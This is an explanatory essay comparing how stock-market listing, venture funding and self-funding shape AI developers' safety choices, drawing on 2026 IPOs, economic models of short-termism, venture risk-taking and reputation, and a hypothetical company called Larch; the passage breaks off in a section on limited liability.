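# Does going public push AI companies to put growth before safety? Listed, investor-funded and self-funded firms compared

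## How AI companies are funded and what counts as a safety choice

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), fund their work with money from customers, investors or both. A company goes public when it first sells shares to the general public in an initial public offering (IPO), after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. Critics of the AI industry worry that outside shareholders, and stock markets in particular, push developers to grow quickly at the expense of safety. Some also believe that a firm funded by its own sales can be more careful.

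The worry about stock markets was hypothetical for the newer AI companies until 2026. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June and raised $75 billion. Anthropic followed in November with a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has postponed its listing. Direct evidence of how listing affects these firms therefore covers six months at most, and much of the argument has to rely on economic reasoning and evidence from other industries.

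### From the first customer to the stock exchange

Larch is an imaginary company that charges law firms a monthly fee for a program that checks contracts. These customers can cancel, and they can demand whatever their agreements promise, but they get no seat on the board. Larch has taken no outside money, so it has no investors to repay, and its founders alone decide whether to spend a good year's profit on testing, hiring or paying themselves. They still depend on their customers. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* described corporate customers who were already having second thoughts about their AI spending and looking at cheaper models. If its customers do the same, a firm without investors can lose its income within a few months.

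Larch then decides to train its own model. This costs far more than the law firms pay, so Larch turns to venture capital, which is money that a fund invests in young private companies in exchange for shares. Suppose the fund pays $20 million for a fifth of Larch. In such a deal, the fund commonly also gets a seat on the board, regular access to the accounts and a veto over a few large decisions, such as a sale of the company. Larch does not have to repay the $20 million, but the fund has its own investors, often pension schemes and universities, and typically has about ten years to repay them. To do that, it must sell its Larch shares to a bigger company, another investor or the public.

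Liquidity is the ability to turn shares into cash, and a stock exchange is only one source of it. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested in Anthropic in 2021 and later went bankrupt. Its administrators sold the stake, roughly 8% of Anthropic, to institutional buyers in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record*. Anthropic's shares did not trade on a stock exchange until two years later.

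Larch's next funding comes from a large technology company that also rents out computing power. Larch gets part of the money at once and the rest only when it reaches agreed milestones. Augment Pulse described Amazon's commitment to Anthropic, up to $33 billion in all, as having instalments of this kind. A partner like this earns money from Larch's computing bills from the first month, so it has less need than a venture fund to sell its shares by a certain date. Such partners have influence through their contracts, so they don't need votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, explained that one class of the company's shares carries no votes and that the holders of this class are mainly strategic business partners.

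OpenAI's costs in 2025 came to $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing stood at $895.4 billion in November 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Cousins (2026) reported in July, in *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm*, that one of Anthropic's agreements commits it to pay SpaceX, a direct competitor, $1.25 billion a month. That is more than a fifth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. Such bills fall due whether or not a company is listed, so some of the pressure to keep revenue growing would remain even if shareholders didn't push for growth.

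By this stage Larch's employees own shares that are worth a lot on paper but are hard to sell. Larch can help with a tender offer, an organised sale in which employees or early investors of a private company sell shares to new investors. It might agree a price with the buyers and give each employee a few weeks to sell up to a fifth of their shares. The proceeds go to the sellers, and Larch gets nothing. Employees usually have no right to a tender offer, but they can leave for a rival whose shares are easier to sell.

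The last step is the listing. In the United States, a company may first send the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, a confidential draft of its prospectus (Form S-1), which sets out its accounts, governance and risks. When Anthropic did this, it said the step gave it the option to go public after the review. On the day of the listing, Larch sells new shares and keeps the proceeds, and older shareholders may sell some of their shares too. Anthropic stated on the cover of its prospectus that it would receive nothing from shares sold by existing holders, so the sum "raised" in a listing can be larger than the sum the company receives.

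The new shareholders cannot ask Larch for their money back either. They get cash by selling their shares to other investors, which takes seconds, and they will hold them for anywhere from a few hours to twenty years. They can expect regular accounts and usually a vote, but the vote may count for little. At Anthropic, a company that the founders own holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. Public investors can always decide how much they are willing to pay for shares. Axios suggested that some might pay less for Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

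Founders, staff and early funds generally have to wait longer to sell because of a lock-up, a period after listing in which insiders may sell only some of their shares or none. Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November gave the earliest resale dates and later dates on which more shares might become eligible, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The share price in the months after a listing therefore matters a great deal to employees.

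Almost everything Larch's funders can demand concerns money and control. A venture fund may be able to block a merger, but it would rarely have the right to block the release of a model. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* considers whether the authority to stop an AI company might lie with management's own policy, customers, computing partners, public shareholders or a trust set up for the purpose. It concludes that none of the five can currently impose a pause, though it counts only pauses that follow a rule the company accepted beforehand. Funders can still affect safety through budgets, deadlines and the choice of who runs the company.

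### Outside shareholders, a listing and a profit

Larch's history involves three separate questions about a company: whether it has outside shareholders, whether its shares trade on an exchange, and whether it makes a profit. The opposite of a public company is a private one, and many private companies lose money on a scale that few listed ones could match. People who contrast "public" companies with "product-first" ones, meaning firms that must sell a product at a profit to survive, tend to treat the three questions as one.

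OpenAI, which is private, had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion. Cape Fear Advisors noted that the writer Ed Zitron made these figures public and the *Financial Times* verified them. Cousins put the company's first profit no earlier than 2029 or 2030. OpenAI can still raise money from investors while private. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described a new round of financing in November. Google, by contrast, has been publicly traded for more than twenty years and has long earned large profits by selling a product, advertising.

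Where the main developers stood in December 2026:

| Developer | Outside shareholders | Shares on an exchange | Finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Since 2004 | Long profitable, mainly from advertising |
| Meta (Llama, Muse) | Yes | Since 2012 | Long profitable, mainly from advertising |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI (Grok) | Yes | Since June 2026 | Raised $75bn at its listing |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes | Since November 2026 | Operating profit of $974m in the second quarter of 2026, loss of $567m in the third |
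| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | No, listing postponed | Operating loss of $20.9bn in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Yes, since June 2026 | No | Founder's money first, then a round of over $7bn |
| Midjourney (image generator) | Grew without venture capital | No | Built its business on subscriptions |

The last two rows are the closest to self-funded firms, which pay for their growth with their founders' money and their sales. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, no longer belongs with them because it closed its first outside funding in June 2026. The technology group Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the main backers, although DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share himself, according to Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. By November, Chinese company records also listed two state telecoms operators and several investment firms as backers of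 a further round, as Yicai Global reported in *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Even when it was self-funded, DeepSeek was hardly product-first, because Liang paid for it with his hedge fund's profits and it could give models away without worrying much about sales. The term "self-funded" therefore covers both firms that depend on a rich founder and firms that depend on paying customers, and the two kinds face very different pressures.

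Profit is also hard to measure. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. But $72.4 billion of it came from changes in the book value of financing instruments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026). Anthropic had issued notes that investors could turn into shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules made the company record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the company profitable based on its cash inflow of $3.9 billion over the same six months. He attributed the whole loss to the rising share price, though about $8 billion of it had other causes.

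In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on the ordinary measure. Rijo attributed the loss to $5 billion of short-term computing. On an adjusted measure that Mowshowitz quoted from Bloomberg, the company had a profit margin of 11% in the same quarter. Anyone claiming that profitable developers behave better or worse therefore needs to specify how they measure profit.

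Anthropic also shows that it is hard to tell how a company is funded from the label "product-first". *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion before its listing and still had $131 billion of that. By those figures, sales were covering most of its running costs, which is what people usually mean by living on a product. But it was also one of the most heavily funded private companies in history, and it had promised computing suppliers several times the cash it held.

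### What counts as a safety choice

A safety choice is a decision that trades speed or revenue for lower risk. Larch makes one if it holds a finished model back for six weeks of extra testing, opens it to only fifty vetted customers when thousands would pay, or moves thirty engineers from a new feature to the team that looks for dangerous behaviour.

A decision counts as a safety choice only if safety and revenue conflict, because only then can an observer learn which the managers put first. Publishing a set of principles does not qualify, because it costs almost nothing. Neither does a fix that customers were already demanding. If banks refuse to buy Larch's program until it stops inventing clauses, fixing it serves both safety and revenue.

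In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from public release because it judged the risk too high. This fits the definition of a safety choice because Anthropic gave up immediate sales, but the motive remains open. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, pointed out that the company was reportedly preparing to list and that the decision might pay off in the long run. A reputation for caution is worth money to a firm that sells to large businesses. To judge the motive, an outsider would need to know how much revenue Anthropic expected to lose and how much goodwill it expected to gain, and companies do not publish such estimates.

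Most safety choices are far less visible than that one. If extra tests delay a model by three weeks, outsiders won't know unless someone leaks the original release date. Even a known delay could be due to caution, a shortage of computing power, an ordinary software fault or an order from officials. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* says that when a model goes offline, it is similarly hard to tell from outside whether the company had bound itself to the pause or others imposed it. The essay proposes looking at the terms, such as whether the pause applies before release and whether it follows a rule set in advance. This helps with formal pauses but does little to reveal everyday decisions to run or skip one more test.

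Companies' own accounts also need to be read with some care, because companies write them for particular audiences. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic, in its prospectus for investors, had played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal company. The same managers might well stress those sacrifices when speaking to regulators or to researchers they hope to hire.

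Going public changes what outsiders can see, which makes firms harder to compare. As Cousins explained, a company that lists has to produce risk analyses and disclose lawsuits, including those alleging safety negligence. Private developers disclose much less. If reports of trouble at a developer rise after it lists, the company may have become less careful, or it may only have started to report things it used to keep private.

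### What would count as an answer

The effect of a listing on safety is the difference between what Anthropic decides about its next model as a listed company and what it would have decided about the same model in the same month if it had stayed private. Only the first decision happens, so every study of the question has to find a stand-in for the second.

Anthropic's safety choices could be compared with its own earlier ones, but between April and November 2026 its models became more capable, its competitors caught up in places and its computing bills grew, and any of these could alter its choices regardless of a listing. They could also be compared with those of a developer that stayed private, such as OpenAI, but companies choose when to list. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled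 out a listing that year and named safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) among the work the company had to do first. He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", and the likely date moved to 2027, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.

If Altman meant what he said, developers with urgent safety work are more likely to stay private for now. A comparison of private and listed developers will then partly reflect which firms chose to list, rather than how listing affected them. This is called a selection effect. A company losing $20.9 billion a year may have had other reasons to keep its accounts private, but those reasons would also create a selection effect.

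A fairer test would compare two similar developers that both planned to list, one of which had to withdraw because share prices fell that month for reasons unrelated to AI. The seven companies in the table include no such pair.

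## Why selling shares could push a company toward growth

Without such a pair, the case that selling shares changes a company's behaviour rests largely on economic theory. Most of that theory is older than the AI industry and concerns ordinary spending, such as research or customer service. It also applies to safety choices because their costs show up in this quarter's sales, while their benefits come later and are hard to see. Short-termism means favouring results that investors can see soon over larger benefits of that kind.

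### Why managers inflate results that fool nobody

The economist Jeremy Stein showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) that managers who want a high share price may raise this year's profit by cutting work that would have paid off later, even if investors are never fooled. This counters an old objection to worries about short-termism, which is that managers have no reason to make such cuts because investors should expect them and mark the shares down.

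In his model, a company's earnings are partly lasting and partly luck, and nobody, including the manager, can tell the two apart. Investors use earnings to forecast the company's future. The manager can quietly raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, for instance by skimping on customer service. She plans to sell some of her own shares this year and keep the rest.

If investors believed that managers never inflated earnings, they would take an extra dollar of earnings as a sign of lasting strength, and every manager would be tempted to inflate. So investors assume that earnings are somewhat inflated and subtract the excess. A manager can't change that assumption by behaving well. If she stops inflating, investors still subtract the usual amount and undervalue her company. Stein compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both gain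 from cooperating but each does better by defecting.

The size of the problem depends on three numbers. Let r be the yearly return that shareholders require, π the fraction of her shares that the manager is about to sell, and α the weight that investors put on the latest earnings in their forecasts. The manager keeps inflating earnings until one more dollar this year would cost the company this many dollars next year:

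(1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + πα / r)

If she plans to sell nothing, π is zero and the formula gives 1 + r, which is also where a patient owner would stop. If r is 10%, α is 0.5 and she is about to sell a tenth of her shares, the formula gives $1.83, compared with $1.10 for the patient owner. If she is about to sell three tenths, it gives $3.93. The figures are this high because investors expect part of the extra dollar to recur every year, and they pay for all those years at once.

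The planned sale represents any reason a manager might care about today's share price. Stein's other examples included the threat of a takeover, pay tied to the share price and the need to issue new shares. Private companies also have to issue shares, so a private developer that has to raise money in six months may worry more about investors' current opinion than a listed one with plenty of cash.

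The weight α helps explain why young companies' shares can soar while the companies lose money for years. If a company's future depends on a product that doesn't exist yet, investors can learn little about that future from its current earnings. Stein repeated a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups, who said they didn't worry about earnings until they turned positive. This exception no longer fully applies to AI developers. Anthropic's profits may still be a poor guide to its future, but investors can extrapolate from its revenue, which grew fourteenfold in a year.

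### What a delay looks like from outside

Suppose Larch is now a large listed company. It has just finished a new model, and its engineers want to test it for another three months. The delay would cost $3 billion in sales now but save $4 billion in later losses, such as lawsuits and departing customers. A patient owner would delay and end up $1 billion better off.

Larch's manager puts a weight of 0.3 on today's share price and 0.7 on the company's long-run value. Investors see only that sales have come in $3 billion short. They can't tell a careful delay from weak demand, and weak demand might last, so they take $6 billion off their estimate of what Larch is worth. In billions of dollars, the manager's score for delaying is:

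0.3 × (−6) + 0.7 × (4 − 3) = −1.1

Releasing the model on time scores zero, so she releases it. If investors could verify the benefit of the delay, they would add $1 billion to their estimate instead. Delaying would then score 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1, and the same manager, with the same investors, would delay the release.

With these figures, Larch's managers would decide against the delay if they gave today's share price a weight above one seventh, or about 14%. The numbers are invented, so they can't show how often managers face such a choice. They also leave out harm to people outside the company, because the $4 billion covers only Larch's own losses.

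Disclosure helps in this example only if it lets investors check what the delay achieved, and length alone doesn't make that possible. The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) complains that the section has little about the risks to everyone else. Even a fully candid risk section wouldn't show investors whether six more weeks of testing had fixed a dangerous fault. A report by an outside evaluator who tested the model before and after those six weeks might show them that.

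Stein's model also implies that safety work is most at risk when outsiders can't see it. He expected managers to protect spending that shows up clearly in the accounts, such as a new factory, and to cut spending that outsiders can't distinguish from ordinary running costs. By that logic, a listed developer would keep a well-known safety institute with a published budget and cut an extra week of testing that outsiders didn't know about.

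He offered Analog Devices, a listed chip maker, as a suggestive case. The company invested in small technology firms through a subsidiary, and those firms' losses didn't appear in its own profit figures until accounting standards changed in 1985. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's in-house research spending kept growing briskly. The timing fits the theory, but this is only one company, and the small firms may have become less attractive for other reasons.

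Defenders of stock markets reply that share prices also reflect distant profits. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* describes how a trader can sell at a gain before a modernised factory pays off, because the share price rises once other investors expect the profits. Anthropic's valuation supports this. Investors valued the company at more than $1 trillion shortly after a quarter with an operating loss, so they were paying for profits many years away.

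Stein's model doesn't contradict any of that, since his investors are also rational and look far ahead. The disagreement is about how much of a company's useful work they can see. Studies had found that share prices usually rise when companies announce new investment. Stein pointed out that this doesn't prove the market rewards patience, because managers under pressure would approve only exceptionally profitable projects, and investors would welcome those even if the company was turning down many good ones. The surveys cited in *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* fit his account better, because they found that managers gave up profitable investments to meet earnings targets.

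Stein was responding to the economist Michael Jensen, who thought that market pressure stops managers from wasting shareholders' money. It probably does stop some waste, but investors can't tell a safety delay from waste if they can't see its benefits.

### Venture funds need a few huge successes

Venture capital creates a different pressure by encouraging risk-taking. The law professors Broughman and Wansley (2023) explained in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that most of a fund's gains come from one or two companies that return at least ten times the money invested.

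Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of twenty companies. Each company can follow a cautious plan that is certain to triple the fund's money, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of multiplying it by fifty and a 90% chance of losing it all. If all twenty are cautious, the fund gets $600 million. If all twenty gamble, on average two succeed and return $500 million each, for a total of $1 billion, so the fund prefers the gamble. But a founder has only one company, and taking the gamble would mean a 90% chance of ending up with nothing.

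Broughman and Wansley argued that funds use an unspoken bargain to persuade reluctant founders to pursue the riskier strategy. In return, the fund can let the founders sell some shares early, leave them in charge when the company struggles and give them a soft landing if it fails.

The terms of the shares can push founders the same way. Say the fund that paid $20 million for a fifth of Larch can choose, when the company is sold, between taking a fifth of the price and getting its $20 million back before anyone else is paid. If Larch is sold for $25 million, the fund takes its $20 million back and everyone else shares $5 million. If the fund had ordinary shares, the others would share $20 million. If Larch is sold for $1 billion, the fund does better by taking its fifth, and the others get $800 million. The founders would get so little from a modest sale that they may as well risk it for a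 chance at a much larger one.

An accident that destroys one of the twenty companies costs the fund $10 million, the same as any other failure. Broughman and Wansley concluded that people outside the bargain, and society at large, bear risk without being paid for it. The fund's limited life also adds some pressure to move quickly. A year's delay matters a great deal in the fund's ninth year, when it has to find a buyer for its shares, though it may not matter much in the third.

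A listing could weaken this argument, which is about taking venture money. Venture investors have commonly used stock market listings as a "harvesting" moment, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024). Once the funds have sold, their deadlines no longer matter to the company. Public investors may also be more sober. The investor Songyi Yoon, quoted in EMARKETER's *IPOs test investor appetite for unprofitable AI giants*, thought that venture funds invest in promise, while the public market puts more value on profits and practical business models.

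Investors may still favor risk after a company goes public, though. Many public shareholders spread their money even more widely than a venture fund does, and diversified investors also encourage each company to take more risk, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. In any case, the argument fits the largest AI developers less well than a typical start-up, because so much of their money came from technology companies that sell computing.

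### Money that is impatient for growth

The business scholar Clayton Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor thought that investors' expectations matter more than who the investors are. They advised seeking investors who are patient for growth but impatient for profit. Investors who want profit early force a new company to find out whether customers will pay a good price, and to keep its costs low enough that it can still change course. Investors who put growth before profit push it into the biggest and most obvious markets, where costs rise ahead of revenue until the company has little choice about its strategy.

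Just before SpaceX listed, McDonald (2026) applied this idea to SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic in *When good money goes bad*. He argued that a company that goes public at a value of $1 trillion is, almost by definition, taking money from investors who are impatient for growth, because the price already reflects expectations of enormous success.

McDonald accepted that growing as fast as possible can make sense if a product becomes more useful as more people use it and customers find it hard to leave, because one company may then win the whole market. But he thought this happens far less often than founders and their backers claim. Amazon put growth first for years and won, but in his view it had a workable way of making a profit early on and chose not to use it. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 suggests it may be in a similar position, although its loss in the following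 quarter makes this less certain.

Christensen's advice is about how a new business survives, not about safety, so it bears on safety only through costs. A developer that has signed computing contracts sized for next year's revenue will struggle to afford a three-month delay. The advice also doesn't clearly support careful AI development, because investors who are impatient for profit may object to expensive testing too. And the Christensen Institute gives this advice for the early stages of a new business, which hardly describes a company of Anthropic's size.

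*Growth versus Margins* (Aghion and Stein, 2008) explains how a company can get stuck in a growth strategy. In their model, a manager divides her effort between raising sales and raising the profit on each sale, and investors try to judge her ability from the results. If investors think she is working mainly on sales, they learn most about her ability from the sales figures, so the share price responds mostly to those. That gives her a reason to keep working on sales, which confirms what investors thought.

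Once most potential customers have bought the product, the manager should shift some effort from growth to cutting costs. But sales would then disappoint the investors watching them, so she pursues growth for too long and later switches too sharply. Aghion and Stein used the example of Amazon, whose founder, Jeff Bezos, described four years focused only on growth, followed by almost two years spent nearly exclusively on lowering costs. Their model doesn't include safety work. A safety team that improves neither sales nor profit margins would presumably do badly in both periods, first because it slows releases and then because it costs money.

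A listing might also relieve the pressure for growth. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* pointed out that a listing would make Anthropic less reliant on private capital and on Google and Amazon. Stein's model supports this, because managers with large cash reserves don't have to impress investors before the company next sells shares.

Anthropic has probably not reached that position. Alongside the listing, it sold another $26 billion of shares privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Even if the company received all the proceeds of both sales, it would have about $238 billion in cash, little more than a quarter of its computing commitments. Mowshowitz expected it to need more computing than it had already ordered. Revenue will cover some of the bill, but Anthropic may well have to sell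 shares again, and in Stein's model, expecting another sale is enough to make the current share price matter. A company's cash relative to its commitments may therefore be a better guide to this pressure than whether it is listed.

### Employees with shares to sell

Safety choices depend partly on staff, who decide whether to report a problem or argue for a delay. NPR reported that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of its shares at the time of the listing. That averages about $44 million each, though the holdings are surely very uneven. If a safety delay lowered the share price by 5%, the staff would lose $11.6 billion on paper.

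Employees also owned shares before the listing, and some could sell them in tender offers. In early 2026, many chose not to sell in an offer that valued Anthropic at $350 billion, according to SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026). Keeping their shares gave them a reason to care about the company's future. They were also betting on a higher price, and after its first day on the exchange the company was worth about five times the offer's valuation.

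Anthropic's listing gave employees a share price that changes by the second and dates on which they can sell. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at that day's close and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). An employee waiting for the next selling date has the same incentive as Stein's manager, but much less influence on the price.

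A company could remove this incentive by banning staff from selling their shares for many years. Aghion and Stein explained that few do because people sometimes need cash urgently, and shares motivate them less if they can't sell them at those times. Executives can typically exercise all their stock options after four or five years.

Anthropic has tried to deal with the problem through hiring. According to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate, writing on an anonymous workplace site, said they had answered that they wouldn't be happy. The question may put off people who care mostly about money. But the answer Anthropic hopes for is easy to guess, and some candidates reportedly spend more than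 $4,000 on coaching for these interviews.

Its seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth. This weakens their personal interest in the share price, though they may still want it to be high so that they can give more. Wealth could even make staff more willing to speak up. An engineer who has already sold $4 million of shares can more easily afford to resign over a safety decision than a colleague whose savings are all in shares that can't be sold yet.

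### Founders and diversified shareholders as a brake

Founders can often list a company without giving up control. Investors accepted shares with unequal votes when Google listed in 2004, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has majority control with 13.6% of the company's equity. Anthropic's founders also kept their majority of the votes on most matters. Such control makes a hostile takeover very difficult, which removes one of the reasons Stein gives for a company to worry about its current share price, but not others, such as the need to sell more shares or keep employees happy. Control also lets founders pursue their own goals, which may include growth.

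Diversified shareholders may also restrain a company. For example, a pension fund might own 1% of every listed company, including an AI developer that releases a model early. The release adds $5 billion to the developer's value but causes fraud and disruption that cost other listed companies $20 billion. The fund gains $50 million on the developer and loses $200 million on its other holdings, so it would have preferred a delay. A founder whose wealth is all in the developer would be happy with the release.

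A Meta shareholder, James McRitchie, took this argument to court in Delaware, where Meta is incorporated. He claimed that Meta's directors should manage the company for investors who own shares across the economy, and that they had put user engagement ahead of preventing harm to society. Judge Laster dismissed the case in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company, though a company can choose a different rule in its charter. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog agreed with the outcome but argued that boards are still free to consider the wider interests of diversified investors.

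However, diversified investors may not want AI developers to slow down. Seven large companies with a stake in AI make up roughly 35% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from about 12% a decade ago, according to Universal Asset Owners' *What a Universal Owner Actually Owns When It Owns AI* (2026). A fund that tracks the index gains a lot when spending on AI grows. It also has no financial reason to consider harms that never affect share prices, such as a chatbot's damage to someone's mental health.

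Founder control also limits the influence of diversified shareholders. Institutional investors, many of them legally required to diversify, owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares in 2023 but couldn't outvote Zuckerberg. The same would be true at Anthropic on any matter where the founders have a majority, so investors who wanted a slower release would have to persuade the founders or sell their shares.

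## Whether living on product sales protects safety

A self-funded firm has no outside investors to persuade. If Larch had never sold shares, its founder would own all of it, and no fund would need to sell its stake by a certain year. She could let the company grow slowly. In the earlier example of the three-month delay, she would choose to wait because she would have no share price to protect.

She would also have to please her customers. A company with plenty of investor money can disappoint its customers for a year or two and carry on, but Larch would soon run short of money if they cancelled. The best case for the product-first firm combines an owner who can wait with customers who won't put up with a bad product.

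### What a firm loses by cheating

A firm's reputation is worth only as much as the future profits that depend on it. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, the economists Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when those profits are large enough to stop a firm from cheating on quality. They assumed that courts can't enforce promises about quality and that managers don't value honesty for its own sake. In their model, buyers discover a product's quality only by using it, but then they all tell each other. A firm that cheats earns extra profit for one period, and after that nobody trusts its promises again.

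Say Larch earns $100 million a year while it checks its program properly. If it skipped the checks, it could earn $400 million in one year and would then lose its customers. At a required return of 10% a year, the honest profits are worth $1 billion today (100 / 0.1) and the year of cheating is worth $364 million (400 / 1.1), so the founder keeps checking. With r as the required return, honesty pays as long as:

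profit from a year of cheating / yearly honest profit < (1 + r) / r

The right-hand side falls from 11 when r is 10% to 4 when r is 33%. Larch's founder would start to be tempted once r reaches 33%.

If competitors force Larch to lower its prices, so that both profit figures fall by $80 million, the honest profits are worth $200 million and the year of cheating $291 million, and the same founder cheats. Klein and Leffler's main result is that when competition pushes the price down to the cost of making a good product, a firm gains by cheating even though every buyer will find out. Customers have to pay more than that cost to keep a firm honest, and the companies that were looking for cheaper AI models in 2026 may have been weakening the protection that the higher price gives them.

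The calculation doesn't depend directly on who owns the shares. A listed company with wide profit margins has more to lose by cheating than a self-funded one with thin margins. Ownership matters mainly through r, the discount rate. A founder who plans to keep her company for thirty years may accept a low return and value distant profits highly. But if she can't raise money and has to pay her staff next month, she may act as if r were very high.

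Slow growth weakens this safeguard. Klein and Leffler noted that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because it has more future sales to lose. If Larch's honest profits grew by 5% a year, they would be worth $2 billion instead of $1 billion. If everyone knows when a firm will close, no premium is enough, because in its last year it has no future sales to lose. A self-funded developer that expects a competitor to make its product worthless by next summer is in nearly that position.

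Outside investment can even strengthen a firm's reason to stay honest. Klein and Leffler argued that when a firm spends money it can't recover, such as on advertising or a carpet cut to fit one shop, it stands to lose the value of that spending if customers leave. A developer that has spent billions of its investors' dollars training a model therefore has a great deal to lose.

### Safety that buyers can't see

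All of this assumes that customers eventually learn how good the product they bought is. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for products whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. Car repairs are the usual example, because an owner whose car runs again still can't tell whether it needed the new part.

Some examples in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) suggest that sellers do take advantage of less informed buyers. One survey estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. In Switzerland, the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors may differ from other patients in other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if well-informed buyers are harder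 to exploit.

Much of an AI model's safety is similarly hard to judge, though the usual problem is too little work rather than too much. Suppose careful testing reduces a Larch customer's yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Over ten years, a customer would have a 99% chance of seeing no accident with the untested program, compared with 99.9% with the tested one. Few customers could tell from experience which program they had, so Larch would lose few sales by skipping the tests, however much its customers cared about accidents.

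Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed that competition can keep sellers honest under certain conditions. One is that either buyers can check what the seller did or the law protects them from getting too little. A large bank with its own testing team might meet that condition, but a ten-person law firm would have to rely on an outside evaluator.

Customers can do more about faults they notice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Agencies will therefore pay more for a safer chatbot, which gives the developer a reason to improve it even if nobody holds the developer responsible.

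The developer may still do too little safety work. In Tsoy's model, it pays for that work first and bargains over fees afterwards, so the agencies keep part of the benefit. If the work saves the agencies $10 million but raises the fees they pay by only $5 million, the developer won't spend $6 million on it.

The agencies, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit, because having fewer accidents helps each one compete with the others. This is encouraging for small product-first firms that build on another company's model. But Tsoy considered only everyday errors that more training data can reduce, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and left out catastrophic risks.

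### Harm to people who aren't customers

Even customers who could see everything would care mostly about their own safety. In a variation on the delay example, the three months of testing still cost Larch $3 billion in sales but save it only $2 billion in later losses, instead of $4 billion. The testing also spares people who have never dealt with Larch $20 billion of damage, perhaps from fraud that criminals would have committed with the model.

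The patient, self-funded owner now releases the model, because delaying would leave her $1 billion worse off. The manager of a listed Larch releases it too. Having no investors made the owner more careful when Larch itself bore the losses, but it gives her no financial reason to prevent losses to others. A diversified pension fund that owned shares in the companies hit by the fraud would at least have a financial reason to want the delay, but a self-funded firm has no such shareholder.

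The owner does have more freedom to be generous. If she valued each dollar of strangers' losses at just over five cents of her own money, she would choose the delay, and no shareholder could object to the $1 billion it cost her. But a less scrupulous owner would be just as free to reject the delay, and customers would have little reason to stop her.

### Damage that a firm can't pay for

Courts could change the owner's calculation by making Larch pay for the damage to strangers. But under limited liability, a company's owners usually can't lose more than they have put into it. If the damage is greater than everything the company owns, the victims are not compensated for the rest.

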